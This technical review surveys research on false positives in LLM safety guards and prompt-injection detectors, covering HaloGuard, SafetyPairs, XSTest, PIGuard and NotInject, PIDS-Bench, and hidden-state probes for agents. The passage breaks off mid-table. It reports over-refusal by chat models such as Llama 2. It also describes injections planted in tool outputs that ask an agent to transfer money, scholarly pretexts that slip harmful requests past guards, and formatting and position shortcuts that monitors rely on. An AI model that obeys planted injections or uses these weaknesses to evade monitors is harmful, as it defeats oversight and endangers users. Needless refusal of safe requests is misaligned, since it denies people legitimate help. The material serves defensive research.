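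They trace the false positives to the words that editors changed. An editor can make a sexist post about women harmless by replacing "women" with "people". The word "women" then appears only in the sexist version, so a model trained on such pairs learns to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism. Models trained on edits to gender and identity words had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck. Adding other types of edits, such as inserting a negation, reduced the rate, and for hate speech it did so without lowering F1.

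The exception in the last row fits this account. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed words that express emotion, and the trained model learned to pass sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". In pairs for training a guard, the benign prompt should therefore keep the alarming word. If the benign versions of a prompt about bombs all leave out "bomb", the pairs strengthen the shortcut they are supposed to remove.

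### How HaloGuard builds its benign mirrors

HaloGuard, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, applies label edits to a current guard and keeps the alarming words. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers first wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies. Of these, 29 each describe a kind of harm and the legitimate uses closest to it, and 17 describe benign topics such as programming or travel. The policies are divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

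One arson subcategory covers choosing and using accelerants. Its entry lists terms that appear in both harmful and legitimate prompts, such as "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists the harmless uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with this subcategory, such as analysing a fire investigation report.

Every harmful subcategory has a benign counterpart, and the software that assembles the data reports an error if one is missing. The counterpart keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but gives the request one of nine legitimate angles. These are the history of the subject, the law on it, the science behind it, how common it is, press coverage, what public policy should be, medical or forensic work, how the authorities detect and stop the crime, and where a word comes from.

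Each mirror also refers to four to six real statutes, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. About 3% of these references were wrong at first, and the developers corrected them after a search.

A language model then wrote the training prompts. Each call gave it a real prompt to imitate in length and tone, and it produced a harmful prompt and its benign twin. The developers drew their data from a pool that contains 155,769 benign twins. The developers also disguised prompts as role-play, encoded text or code, and report that they applied the same disguises to harmful and benign prompts. Akhi's detector was trained without such disguised benign prompts and learned to treat all encoded text as an attack.

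Mirrors address only false positives on sensitive topics. A guard may also flag ordinary requests far from any policy boundary, for instance because of an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. The developers therefore generated separate benign data for the 17 ordinary topics. The final dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are benign but close to a harmful policy, and 17.2% are ordinary benign prompts.

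After an early version of the model learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, the developers translated both members of each pair into about 45 other languages. They dropped translations in which the translating model had refused or produced repetitive text. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the released English data and between 25.4% and 36.1% of the released data in the other language groups, although it describes each language as balanced between harmful and safe prompts.

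### HaloGuard's scores

The 0.8-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best of the other open guards that the developers tested averages 87.0 and is about nine times the size. The 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of about 92, but its error rates are unclear because *HaloGuard 1.0* reports false positive rates of both 3.5% and 4.7%, and false negative rates of both 9.6% and 7.7%.

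The developers report no ablation that isolates the pairs, so these scores can't be attributed to them. HaloGuard also differs from the other guards in its base model, training set size, imitation of real prompts, ordinary benign data and separately calibrated thresholds for each label, any of which could explain its lead. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same number of prompts, with each benign twin replaced by an unpaired benign prompt on the same topic. The developers keep both members of each pair in the same data split, so they could also measure consistency on held-out pairs, but they don't report it.

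HaloGuard's training data also resembles some of the benchmarks, because the real prompts that the generator imitated include the training sets of four of the seven. The table shows F1 for the smaller version of HaloGuard.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | Best other guard | Imitated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 95.9 | 88.9 | yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | yes |
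| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | yes |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | not listed |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | not listed |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | not listed |

HaloGuard's two largest leads, of 7 to 8 points, are on datasets whose training prompts its own training data imitates. Familiarity with the datasets can't fully explain these leads, because WildGuard was trained on its own dataset and still scored 7 points lower than HaloGuard on it. The OpenAI benchmark is the only one of the seven that tests false positives on a source not listed as imitated, since HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts. HaloGuard leads by 2.7 points on that benchmark.

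The developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors and decided that the benchmark label was wrong in 77% of the false negatives. Correcting those labels lowers the smaller version's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. They checked only errors, which can hardly make a guard look worse, and used their own constitution as the standard. They found wrong labels in only 3% of the false positives and counted the rest as real mistakes by the guard. This finding is more persuasive because it goes against their interest.

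Results are much worse in two language groups. The smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English on the same test. These results probably cover only Hindi and Thai, because the averages reported with them are consistent with a 17-language benchmark that includes no other languages from those groups.

A simple link between language and label does not easily explain this, because harmful prompts are rarer in those languages than in English, so a guard that had learned the link would flag too little. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples, but such examples make up an even smaller share of their Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false positive rate is 22.5%. Whatever the cause, translating both members of each pair does not seem to have been enough.

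### SafetyPairs and image guards

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edited images to change their labels, using a model that can leave most of the picture unchanged. They started with unsafe images from an existing dataset that includes written explanations of why each one violates a policy.

1. A language model reads a description of the image and the explanation, and writes a short instruction for removing the unsafe element. For a child with a cigarette, the instruction might be to replace the cigarette with a pencil.
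2. An image-editing model carries out the instruction four times with different random seeds.
3. Another model answers about five yes-or-no questions about each result. Some check that the unsafe element has changed, and others that the rest has not.
4. The researchers inspect the edited images that pass.

The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, leaving 1,510 pairs. The researchers edited only from unsafe to safe because those edits looked more realistic.

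The questions are about objects, not whether the image is now safe. This makes them easier to answer reliably, but an edit can pass without changing the label. One example in the language model's instructions replaces an attacker's knife with a baseball bat, and the questions only check that the attacker now holds a bat. The picture still shows someone threatening a frightened man. A pair like this would teach a guard that bats are safe, unless the researchers caught it during inspection.

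All eight vision-language models were less accurate when tested on the pairs than on the original dataset. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.1%, and the other models' accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 4.6 points. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe.

Helbling and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of four image encoders, using between 2 and 32 images per class plus edited versions of the unsafe ones. They tested the classifiers on real images from the original dataset. Adding the edited images raised F1 and AUROC, but the paper shows the gains only as curves, without exact numbers. Because the edited images also made the training set larger, a control that added the same number of unrelated safe images instead would show how much of the gain came from pairing.

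All of the edited images are safe, so marks left by the editing model could become a cue for "safe". The real test images have no such marks, so this cue cannot explain the improvement. In use, however, it could lead the guard to pass harmful images that people have altered with a similar model. These classifiers were also trained on very few examples, and the gain may shrink for a guard trained on thousands.

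### Whether legitimate framing becomes a new cue

In HaloGuard's data, each benign mirror differs from its harmful counterpart by taking one of nine legitimate angles. A guard could learn to recognise these angles instead of judging whether the request is harmful. It would then treat references to a statute, a museum or a course as evidence that a prompt is harmless, along with the names of real agencies and cases, which every mirror includes.

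Framing is partly a legitimate feature, because a stated purpose is some evidence of intent, but it is easy to fake. Someone who wants instructions for arson can claim to be writing a history of arson, and the request is just as dangerous.

*HaloGuard 1.0* partly anticipates this. It adds harmful prompts with educational and research pretexts, and it instructs the generator not to treat a harmful request as benign because it is set in the past or in a story. But its figures suggest the correction is incomplete. The source pool has 74,419 prompts that use any of more than 60 disguises, including role-play and claims of authority. Even if all of these were harmful prompts with a scholarly pretext, the 155,769 benign twins would outnumber them by about two to one. Other harmful data in the pool may contain more such pretexts, but the paper does not report how often each framing occurs under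 each label.

Looser pairs might reduce the problem, because freer rewriting makes it less likely that all benign partners follow the same formula. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely than a minimal edit allows, so that the results were more varied and natural. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings they worked better than edits written by people. But freer rewriting also holds fewer cues constant within a pair, so any pattern in the generator's output that differs between the labels can enter the data.

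A more direct remedy, suggested by Kaushik and colleagues' design, is to edit in both directions. A developer could start with real scholarly questions and write a harmful version of each that keeps the scholarly framing but requests working instructions. The framing would then appear under both labels, so the guard would have to classify prompts by the content requested. Developers of monitors that read a model's hidden states face a similar choice between editing in one direction and both when they write a clean version of each attack.

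A flip-rate test would show whether a trained guard relies on framing. The tester would take harmful prompts that the guard catches, add a sentence such as "This is for my journalism course" without changing the request, and count how many the guard then lets through. A neutral sentence of the same length would be the control. Feng and colleagues used this design for refusals in responses, and because HaloGuard's weights are open, anyone could run the same kind of test on its prompts.

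## Experiments that add benign prompts containing suspicious words

Benign contrast prompts take less work to write than counterfactual pairs, because they don't need matching harmful prompts. The best-known examples come from two tests of chat models, and developers of injection detectors have since used similar prompts for training.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often chat models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, each a single English question, with 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning, as in killing a Python process. Others ask about killing weeds, stealing a car in a video game, the definition of a crime, or the password of a fictional spy. *XSTest* also has 200 unsafe prompts, made through small edits to the safe ones, such as replacing the Python process with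 a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about violence or crime in games, sport and similar settings. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", the model's tendency to react too strongly to certain words.

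By 2024, newer chat models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. Mixtral, a language model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. It then rewrote each one into five prompts that were supposed to be harmless but still provoke a refusal. Early rewrites often just added "legal" or moved the crime into a film, so the researchers told Mixtral to avoid both.

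Three other language models labeled each rewrite as safe or unsafe, and those that a majority labeled safe went into the benchmark. A rejected rewrite could still be included if an unmoderated model answered it and the same three models labeled the answer safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts. The hard subset consists of about 1,000 of these prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

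The voting models accepted 16% of harmful prompts, while human experts accepted 8%. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. That may be one reason why WildGuard and the other guards that Tasawong and colleagues tested had low precision on that subset.

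### What changes when a test becomes training data

A test of false positives can consist entirely of benign prompts. But if the prompts added to a training set are all benign, like the 400 questions added to the invented dataset, every feature they share becomes evidence for the label "benign", including their author's writing style.

Label errors also matter more in training than in testing. If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, the score is slightly off, but a guard trained on the same prompts learns to pass some harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that adding harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark to the training data undid a retrained guard's gains on unfamiliar benchmarks and taught it to discount indirect phrasing.

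Once a developer has trained a guard on a test, the guard's score on that test no longer shows how it treats unfamiliar prompts. This is true of XSTest for at least one injection detector, Li and Liu's InjecGuard. Its benign training data includes 450 prompts from a copy of XSTest, the same number as in the full suite, including its unsafe prompts. The "benign" label is correct for an injection detector, because a question about killing a person is not an injection. But a developer who used the same file to train a guard against harmful requests would teach it to allow such requests.

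### How PIGuard finds its trigger words

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the renamed conference version of InjecGuard. It uses a four-step process to find suspicious words by testing the guard.

1. Train DeBERTa V3, a small language model, on 20 public datasets. Add 435 generated attacks in 17 formats that attack data rarely cover, such as JSON, HTML and log files.
2. Run the trained guard on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. No single token can be an attack, so each one that the guard flags is a false positive.
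3. Give GPT-4o-mini random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens, and have it write harmless sentences that contain them. Generate 1,000 sentences this way and use a language model to check that they are harmless.
4. Add the sentences to the benign data and train a new guard from scratch.

This method finds the words a particular guard reacts to, which can differ from the words most common in attacks. The difference matters because a classifier may not use the pattern most strongly tied to a label, as Ravuru and Srivastava found when they audited both of theirs.

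But the search can miss words that cause false positives only when they appear together. Suppose a guard starts from a score of −2, adds 1.5 each for "ignore" and "instructions", and flags any total above 0. A harmless sentence with one of these words scores −0.5 and passes, but one with both scores 1 and gets flagged. The search also can't find cues such as sentence form, length or layout.

The appendix lists 762 new sentences, about 1.2% of the benign training examples, although the main text gives the number as 1,000. The harmfulness check may have removed the rest.

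### NotInject

Li and Liu also built NotInject, a test of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. They first ranked all words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of benign prompts, and calculated a difference for each word w:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's rank in the benign data and R_m is its rank in the attacks, where rank 1 is the most common word. A word that ranks 2,000th in the benign data and 50th in the attacks has a difference of 1,950. GPT-4o-mini filtered the words with the largest differences. Three people with security expertise then scored the remaining words from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average score above 3.

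GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 benign prompts with one of these suspicious words, 113 with two and 113 with three. After an automatic check, Li and Liu reviewed all of them by hand. They call the share of these prompts that a guard lets through its over-defense accuracy.

The three groups differ in topic as well as in the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. If a guard flags more of the prompts with three trigger words, their topics may be part of the reason.

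A guard can also do well on NotInject by not detecting injections at all. Llama Guard 3, which is designed to detect harmful topics, allowed 99.7% of the NotInject prompts but caught only 28.3% of the attacks in the same evaluation. Among the general safety guards in *Safety Reconstructed*, two flagged no NotInject prompts, and the most affected, Granite, flagged 10.6% of the prompts with three suspicious words. NotInject is therefore useful mainly for evaluating detectors that catch injections.

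### The ablation

Li and Liu trained several versions of their guard to separate the effect of the rare-format attacks from that of the repair sentences. The table gives the percentages of NotInject prompts passed, other benign prompts passed, and attacks caught. The attack figure in the fourth row is calculated from the reported average.

| Training | NotInject passed | Other benign passed | Attacks caught |
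|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| With rare-format attacks | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| With repair, retrained | 89.4 | 84.7 | 71.6 |
| With both, fine-tuned | 68.1 | 82.1 | 74.8 |
| With both, retrained | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

Adding the rare-format attacks improved detection but lowered over-defense accuracy by 11 points. All 435 new samples were attacks, with no benign samples written to match them, which is the mistake Akhi made with encoded text. But format is unlikely to fully explain the drop, because NotInject consists of ordinary sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new attacks and the NotInject prompts, so the guard may have learned to associate that model's style with attacks. If so, harmless sentences by GPT-4o-mini would weaken the association regardless of the words they contained. A control with sentences built from random tokens would test this, but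 Li and Liu don't report one.

Retraining the guard from scratch with the new data raised over-defense accuracy by 23 points, while fine-tuning the existing guard on that data raised it by only 4. The researchers do not explain the difference. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the guard exceptions for the new sentences and left most of its old associations in place. Whatever the reason, a developer who fine-tunes a finished guard to avoid retraining it is unlikely to get the full benefit.

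With more repair data, the guard raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 sentences, over-defense accuracy was 74.6%, 87.3% and 92.6%, while the share of attacks caught was 80.6%, 77.4% and 71.1%. Detection fell by more than 9 points across that range, although Li and Liu named the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". They chose 1,000 sentences because that gave the best average of the three measures, one of which is NotInject, so the test influenced the guard it was meant to evaluate.

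### A test made in the same way as the repair

Li and Liu kept NotInject out of the training data because training on it would make the evaluation unfair. However, their appendix shows that they created NotInject and the repair sentences with the same generator, the same generation prompt, and the same combinations of one to three words, and checked both with the same prompt. They chose the NotInject words by counting words in the kind of public datasets they trained the guard on, so many of them may be among the flagged tokens. The paper does not report the overlap.

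The score of 87.3% therefore measures how the guard handles new examples of a kind it saw in training. The guard could reach that score by learning that these words are often harmless, or by recognising how GPT-4o-mini writes a harmless sentence around a given word.

The repair seems to help with unfamiliar benign prompts, but much less than the NotInject score suggests. It removed 64% of the false positives on NotInject. Li and Liu also ran the guard on the hard benign prompts in PINT, a test set from the security company Lakera. There, the repair raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.2%, removing about 27% of the false positives. On their broader benign measure, which combines PINT with WildGuard's test prompts, false positives fell by about 23%. The finished guard still flagged 24% of WildGuard's benign prompts.

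A second experiment shows that a classifier can pass NotInject using only which words and pairs of words a text contains. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) trained a linear classifier on these features alone. It flagged 65.2% of NotInject prompts before NotInject prompts were added to its training data, and 0.6% after. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and other documents, the addition lowered its F1 from 0.770 to 0.730. Its AUROC went from 0.899 to 0.904, so it still ranked attacks above benign text about as well, and the drop in F1 must come mostly from the position of the decision threshold.

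*CAPTURE* (2025) also uses NotInject's trigger words in training data. Its detectors are built for particular domains, such as questions about films or Python, and are trained on InjecGuard's public datasets plus benign prompts that GPT-4o wrote around those words. A good NotInject score would therefore be weak evidence that such a detector can handle suspicious words in general.

### PIDS-Bench and prompts from outside sources

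In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether this kind of repair works on benign prompts from other sources. They evaluated four released detectors and three of their own, built on word counts, DistilBERT and DeBERTa V3.

Shire and Kim's hard benign set has 1,472 prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects. They wrote or commissioned 600 under fixed guidelines, in eight groups such as attack analysis, role-play and harmless commands. The other 872 come from three public collections of user prompts and conversations (LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly). Shire and Kim selected these with a topic filter, not by whether a detector had flagged them. In a sample of 200 from the full set, one annotator confirmed 197 as benign, and a second agreed on all but one verdict. Wrong labels are therefore too rare to explain high false positive rates.

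Shire and Kim then added 419 curated benign prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained the two neural detectors. They trained each version five times with different random seeds. The table gives the average results, in percent, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, curated prompts | 48.1 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 1.2 |
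| False positives, external prompts | 31.4 | 31.0 | 46.1 | 39.0 |
| F1, ordinary test | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| F1, specialised domains | 96.0 | 94.7 | 88.9 | 86.2 |

The repair almost eliminated false positives on curated prompts, but DeBERTa's false positive rate on external prompts changed by no more than the variation between runs. DistilBERT's rate on external prompts fell by 7 percentage points, but the change varied so much between seeds that it may be due to chance (p = 0.13). Shire and Kim call this pattern provenance-sensitive over-defense. A developer who looked only at the combined set would see DeBERTa's false positive rate fall from 38.3% to 18.4% and might conclude that the repair had roughly halved false positives on both kinds of prompts.

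The curated prompts include 75 harmless commands and 75 pieces of fiction or role-play. DeBERTa accepted nearly all of them after the repair, so it had learned to accept, as well as questions, commands and role-play that resembled the prompts in the repair data.

Adding more data of the same kind did not help. When Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 added prompts, the external false positive rate stayed flat for both detectors. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem either. Before the repair, DeBERTa gave about a third of the hard benign prompts scores of at least 0.9 in the run they examined. No threshold that kept F1 at 95% or more brought DeBERTa's external false positive rate below 22.6% on average.

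Shire and Kim also found that the repair lowered F1 on medical, legal, financial and programming text, by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT. It is unclear from these figures whether the repaired detectors missed more attacks or flagged more harmless text.

### Sentence structure and source

External prompts might be hard only because they look more like instructions. To check this, Shire and Kim marked every external prompt that assigns a persona, sets up a hypothetical scene as a directive, or commands the model to execute something. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the others. Within one part of LMSYS, the rates were 62.7% and 38.3%, so the difference does not just reflect a different mixture of sources.

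The flag rate also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The partial correlation between structure and being flagged was 0.248 with source held constant, and the partial correlation between source and being flagged was 0.169 with structure held constant. Both are clearly above zero, but neither is large.

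Structure has the stronger correlation, but the reported rates imply that only about a fifth of the external prompts had the marked structure and that about 63% of the false positives were on prompts without it. The marking rules were deliberately narrow and may have missed other instruction-like wording, but a repair aimed at persona requests and commands would probably still leave many false positives.

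Part of the source effect may come from how Shire and Kim made their training data. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign training prompt, including those from OpenAssistant and Dolly. The paper describes no such rewriting for the attacks from public datasets, which make up about half of the attacks. A detector could therefore learn to treat text that GPT-4o-mini had not rewritten as a sign of an attack. The LMSYS test prompts are in the users' own words, and none of the benign training prompts came from LMSYS.

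ProtectAI v2, a released detector trained on different data, provides some support for this explanation. It flagged only 8.3% of the external prompts but 41.0% of the curated ones, and it caught 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test. But unrewritten text alone is not enough to cause false positives. In the specialised domains, where the benign text also came from outside collections, DistilBERT flagged about 0.2% of the medical examples, 1.0% of the financial ones and 25.4% of the legal ones, though the legal result varied widely between runs. Retraining the detectors on the original benign prompts would show how much the rewriting matters.

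### Repair data matched to the target

Shire and Kim note that they did not try repair prompts drawn from sources like the external ones. Their repair worked almost perfectly on the kind of prompt it contained, so adding benign LMSYS prompts to the training data might reduce false positives on other LMSYS prompts just as well. Their result shows that repair with one pool of curated prompts did not transfer to external ones, but it leaves open whether benign contrast prompts can fix false positives on real traffic.

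A company with a single application may need only matching. It could collect harmless requests that its guard flags, have people check them, and add them to the training data. The reviewers would have to check carefully, because some attacks would probably still be mistaken for harmless requests and added to the data as benign.

A guard that succeeds on a matched source may have learned what LMSYS prompts look like rather than how to judge content. A developer could check this by taking the repair prompts from one collection and testing the guard on another that appears nowhere in its training data. Shire and Kim list retraining with one source left out as future work.

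PIGuard's method also remains untested in this setting, because PIGuard was not one of the seven detectors in the benchmark. The PIDS-Bench repair used prompts that people expected to be difficult, while PIGuard's sentences contain words that the guard had wrongly flagged. Training on those sentences might transfer better.

### PIGuard on text that agents read

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is an independent evaluation that includes PIGuard. Its author, Zhuowen Liu, is not the Liu who helped to develop PIGuard. It compares 15 detectors on tool outputs, which are the emails, records and confirmations that an AI agent reads while it works. Liu took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work, and replayed the correct tool calls with no attack present. This produced 339 outputs that are certain to be benign.

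PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benign outputs. If every flag stopped the agent, 59.8% of the tasks would fail. One flagged output, a short message confirming a password change, got an attack score of 1.00. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, PIGuard flagged 11.0% of the benign outputs.

Formatting causes many of these errors. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from software README files, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. On a separate AgentDojo set that mixed clean and injected outputs, removing the field names cut false positives from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks caught went from 73.1% to 74.3%. Removing formatting is close to a cue edit, and these results show that PIGuard relies on layout as well as words. The repair data consist of sentences with suspicious words and were not designed to correct the reliance on layout.

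The 435 rare-format attacks in PIGuard's training data may have contributed, since they linked JSON, HTML and Markdown to the attack label, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. ProtectAI v2, from a different developer, flagged 30.1% of the same AgentDojo outputs, and the share of README files it flagged also fell from 9.8% to 4.2% when Liu removed the markup.

Liu also measured how many attacks each detector catches when its threshold allows a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the results for four detectors, in percent. The first column uses each detector's default threshold.

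| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard is the best of all 15 detectors on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo at this threshold. Liu traces the BIPIA result to PIGuard's published training data, which contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These include none of the attacks in the test, but they have the same kinds of emails, tables and code around the attacks. BIPIA also makes up half of the attack score in Li and Liu's own evaluation, which therefore probably made PIGuard look too good compared with detectors that had not trained on BIPIA.

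Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it in a new setting. PIGuard's training data contain, as short prompts, 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with one of these 53 instructions and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Similarly, in PIDS-Bench, training on curated prompts with security-related words did not carry over to external prompts.

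These results do not show whether the repair made PIGuard better or worse on tool outputs, because Liu tested only the finished detector. Measuring the repair's effect would require running the same test on Li and Liu's unrepaired version. *PIShield* (2025) lists InjecGuard and PIGuard as separate baselines, but comparing them does not show the effect either, because Liu found that the two released models gave identical scores on every input.

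The Horizon-Labs detector provides indirect evidence that it helps to train a guard on the kind of text it will screen. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant public datasets and found no attack text from AgentDojo, BIPIA or the set used with τ-bench. The detector still caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false positives. But it also has 308 million parameters to PIGuard's 184 million and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time to PIGuard's 512, so the training data may not be the only reason for its lead.

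## Experiments with matched negatives for monitors that read hidden states

HaloGuard's scores don't show how much its paired prompts contributed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measures the effect of each kind of training example by adding one kind at a time. Its injection detectors are linear probes, which read the internal state of the agent they protect.

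### Linear probes as a first filter

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe takes the hidden state h from one layer and one position and calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where p is the estimated probability of an attack. Training sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the model itself unchanged. The injection probes discussed here read the last token before the agent's reply. By then the agent has seen the latest tool output but has not acted on it.

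Probes need little extra compute because the agent has to compute its hidden states anyway. A developer can therefore run a probe on everything and send only what it flags to a slower language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed this arrangement for monitoring high-stakes conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic used it against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Exchanges that their probe flags go to a more accurate second stage instead of being refused, so more false positives are acceptable. Adding probes cut the running cost of their two-stage system by a factor of about eight.

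Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that many of the company's products also run probes on tool outputs to find injections. In a test with coding tasks, the probes lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%. The test measured only attacks, not false alarms, which account for much of the burden of a first filter because each one triggers a second check.

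### Position and length in the standard evaluation

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight models working as agents in AgentDojo's simulated applications. They labelled each moment before the agent acts as positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, and as negative otherwise. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, agent instructions and applications absent from training. These figures are slightly too high because the team picked the best layer using the same test data.

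Kale and Vishwanath call this the standard evaluation. In their version, the negatives are the other moments of attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on from it. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read. To measure how well these differences alone predict the label, they trained a logistic regression on seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together.

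This conversation-statistics baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen during training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. Some of the negatives are trivially easy, because an agent that has not yet called a tool cannot have read an injection. AgentDojo also places its injections at predictable moments, and the injections usually make the tool output longer.

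Dong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing a probe's AUROC on training data with its AUROC on held-out data. The gap narrowed as they added data, and they took this as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But position predicts the label in both sets, so this comparison can miss a probe's reliance on position.

Kale and Vishwanath's baseline extends an idea from *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), which studied a web agent that reads screenshots. A probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. It scored the same when gibberish replaced the malicious text, and it could not tell the two kinds of banner apart (0.489). It did somewhat better at telling malicious banners from harmless commands (0.718), so it may have picked up some content, although the test covered only 20 conversations. For injections in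 text, four numbers such as prompt length were enough for an AUROC of 1.000. One of the four was the difference in length from the clean version of the same step, which reveals whether text was injected and which no deployed monitor would have. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline doesn't include it.

### Five versions of the same moment

Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The runs pair every user task with every attacker task in six attack templates, and also include runs without an attack. The test cases all come from one template, a block of text that claims to be an important message from the user and ends with the user's signature. For each point where an agent had just read such a block, they prepared five versions of what it read, keeping the task and the point in the task the same. In the example below,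 the agent has opened a file to pay a bill.

| Version | What the file contains besides the bill | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The signed block, asking for a transfer to the attacker | Flag |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the block | Flag |
| Clean twin | Nothing | Pass |
| Harmless look-alike | The signed block, with a notice about a meeting | Pass |
| Harmless instruction | A request to a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | Pass |

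The clean twin comes from a separate run without an attack, so the agent might have acted differently before that moment. To check this, Kale and Vishwanath took four of the models and replayed their clean runs with the injections filled in. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the attacked prompt token for token.

Against clean twins, the AUROC of the conversation-statistics baseline dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. The AUROC probably stayed above 0.5 because the attack still makes the text longer. Against look-alikes, which add text of similar length, it was 0.59 to 0.65. The standard probes did better, with a median AUROC of 0.87 against twins in seen applications, so they had learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

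### Retraining on matched negatives

For the repair, Kale and Vishwanath added examples to the standard data. For each training attack that uses the signed block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives, and the plain-text attack as a positive. They also added all the other moments of the clean runs. The additions equal about a tenth of the original data.

They also changed the classifier to a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. To separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the new data, they trained this classifier on the standard data as well. The table gives medians over the six models in seen applications. The last three columns give the percentages flagged at the default threshold.

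| Training | AUROC against twins | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80 | 98 | 98 |
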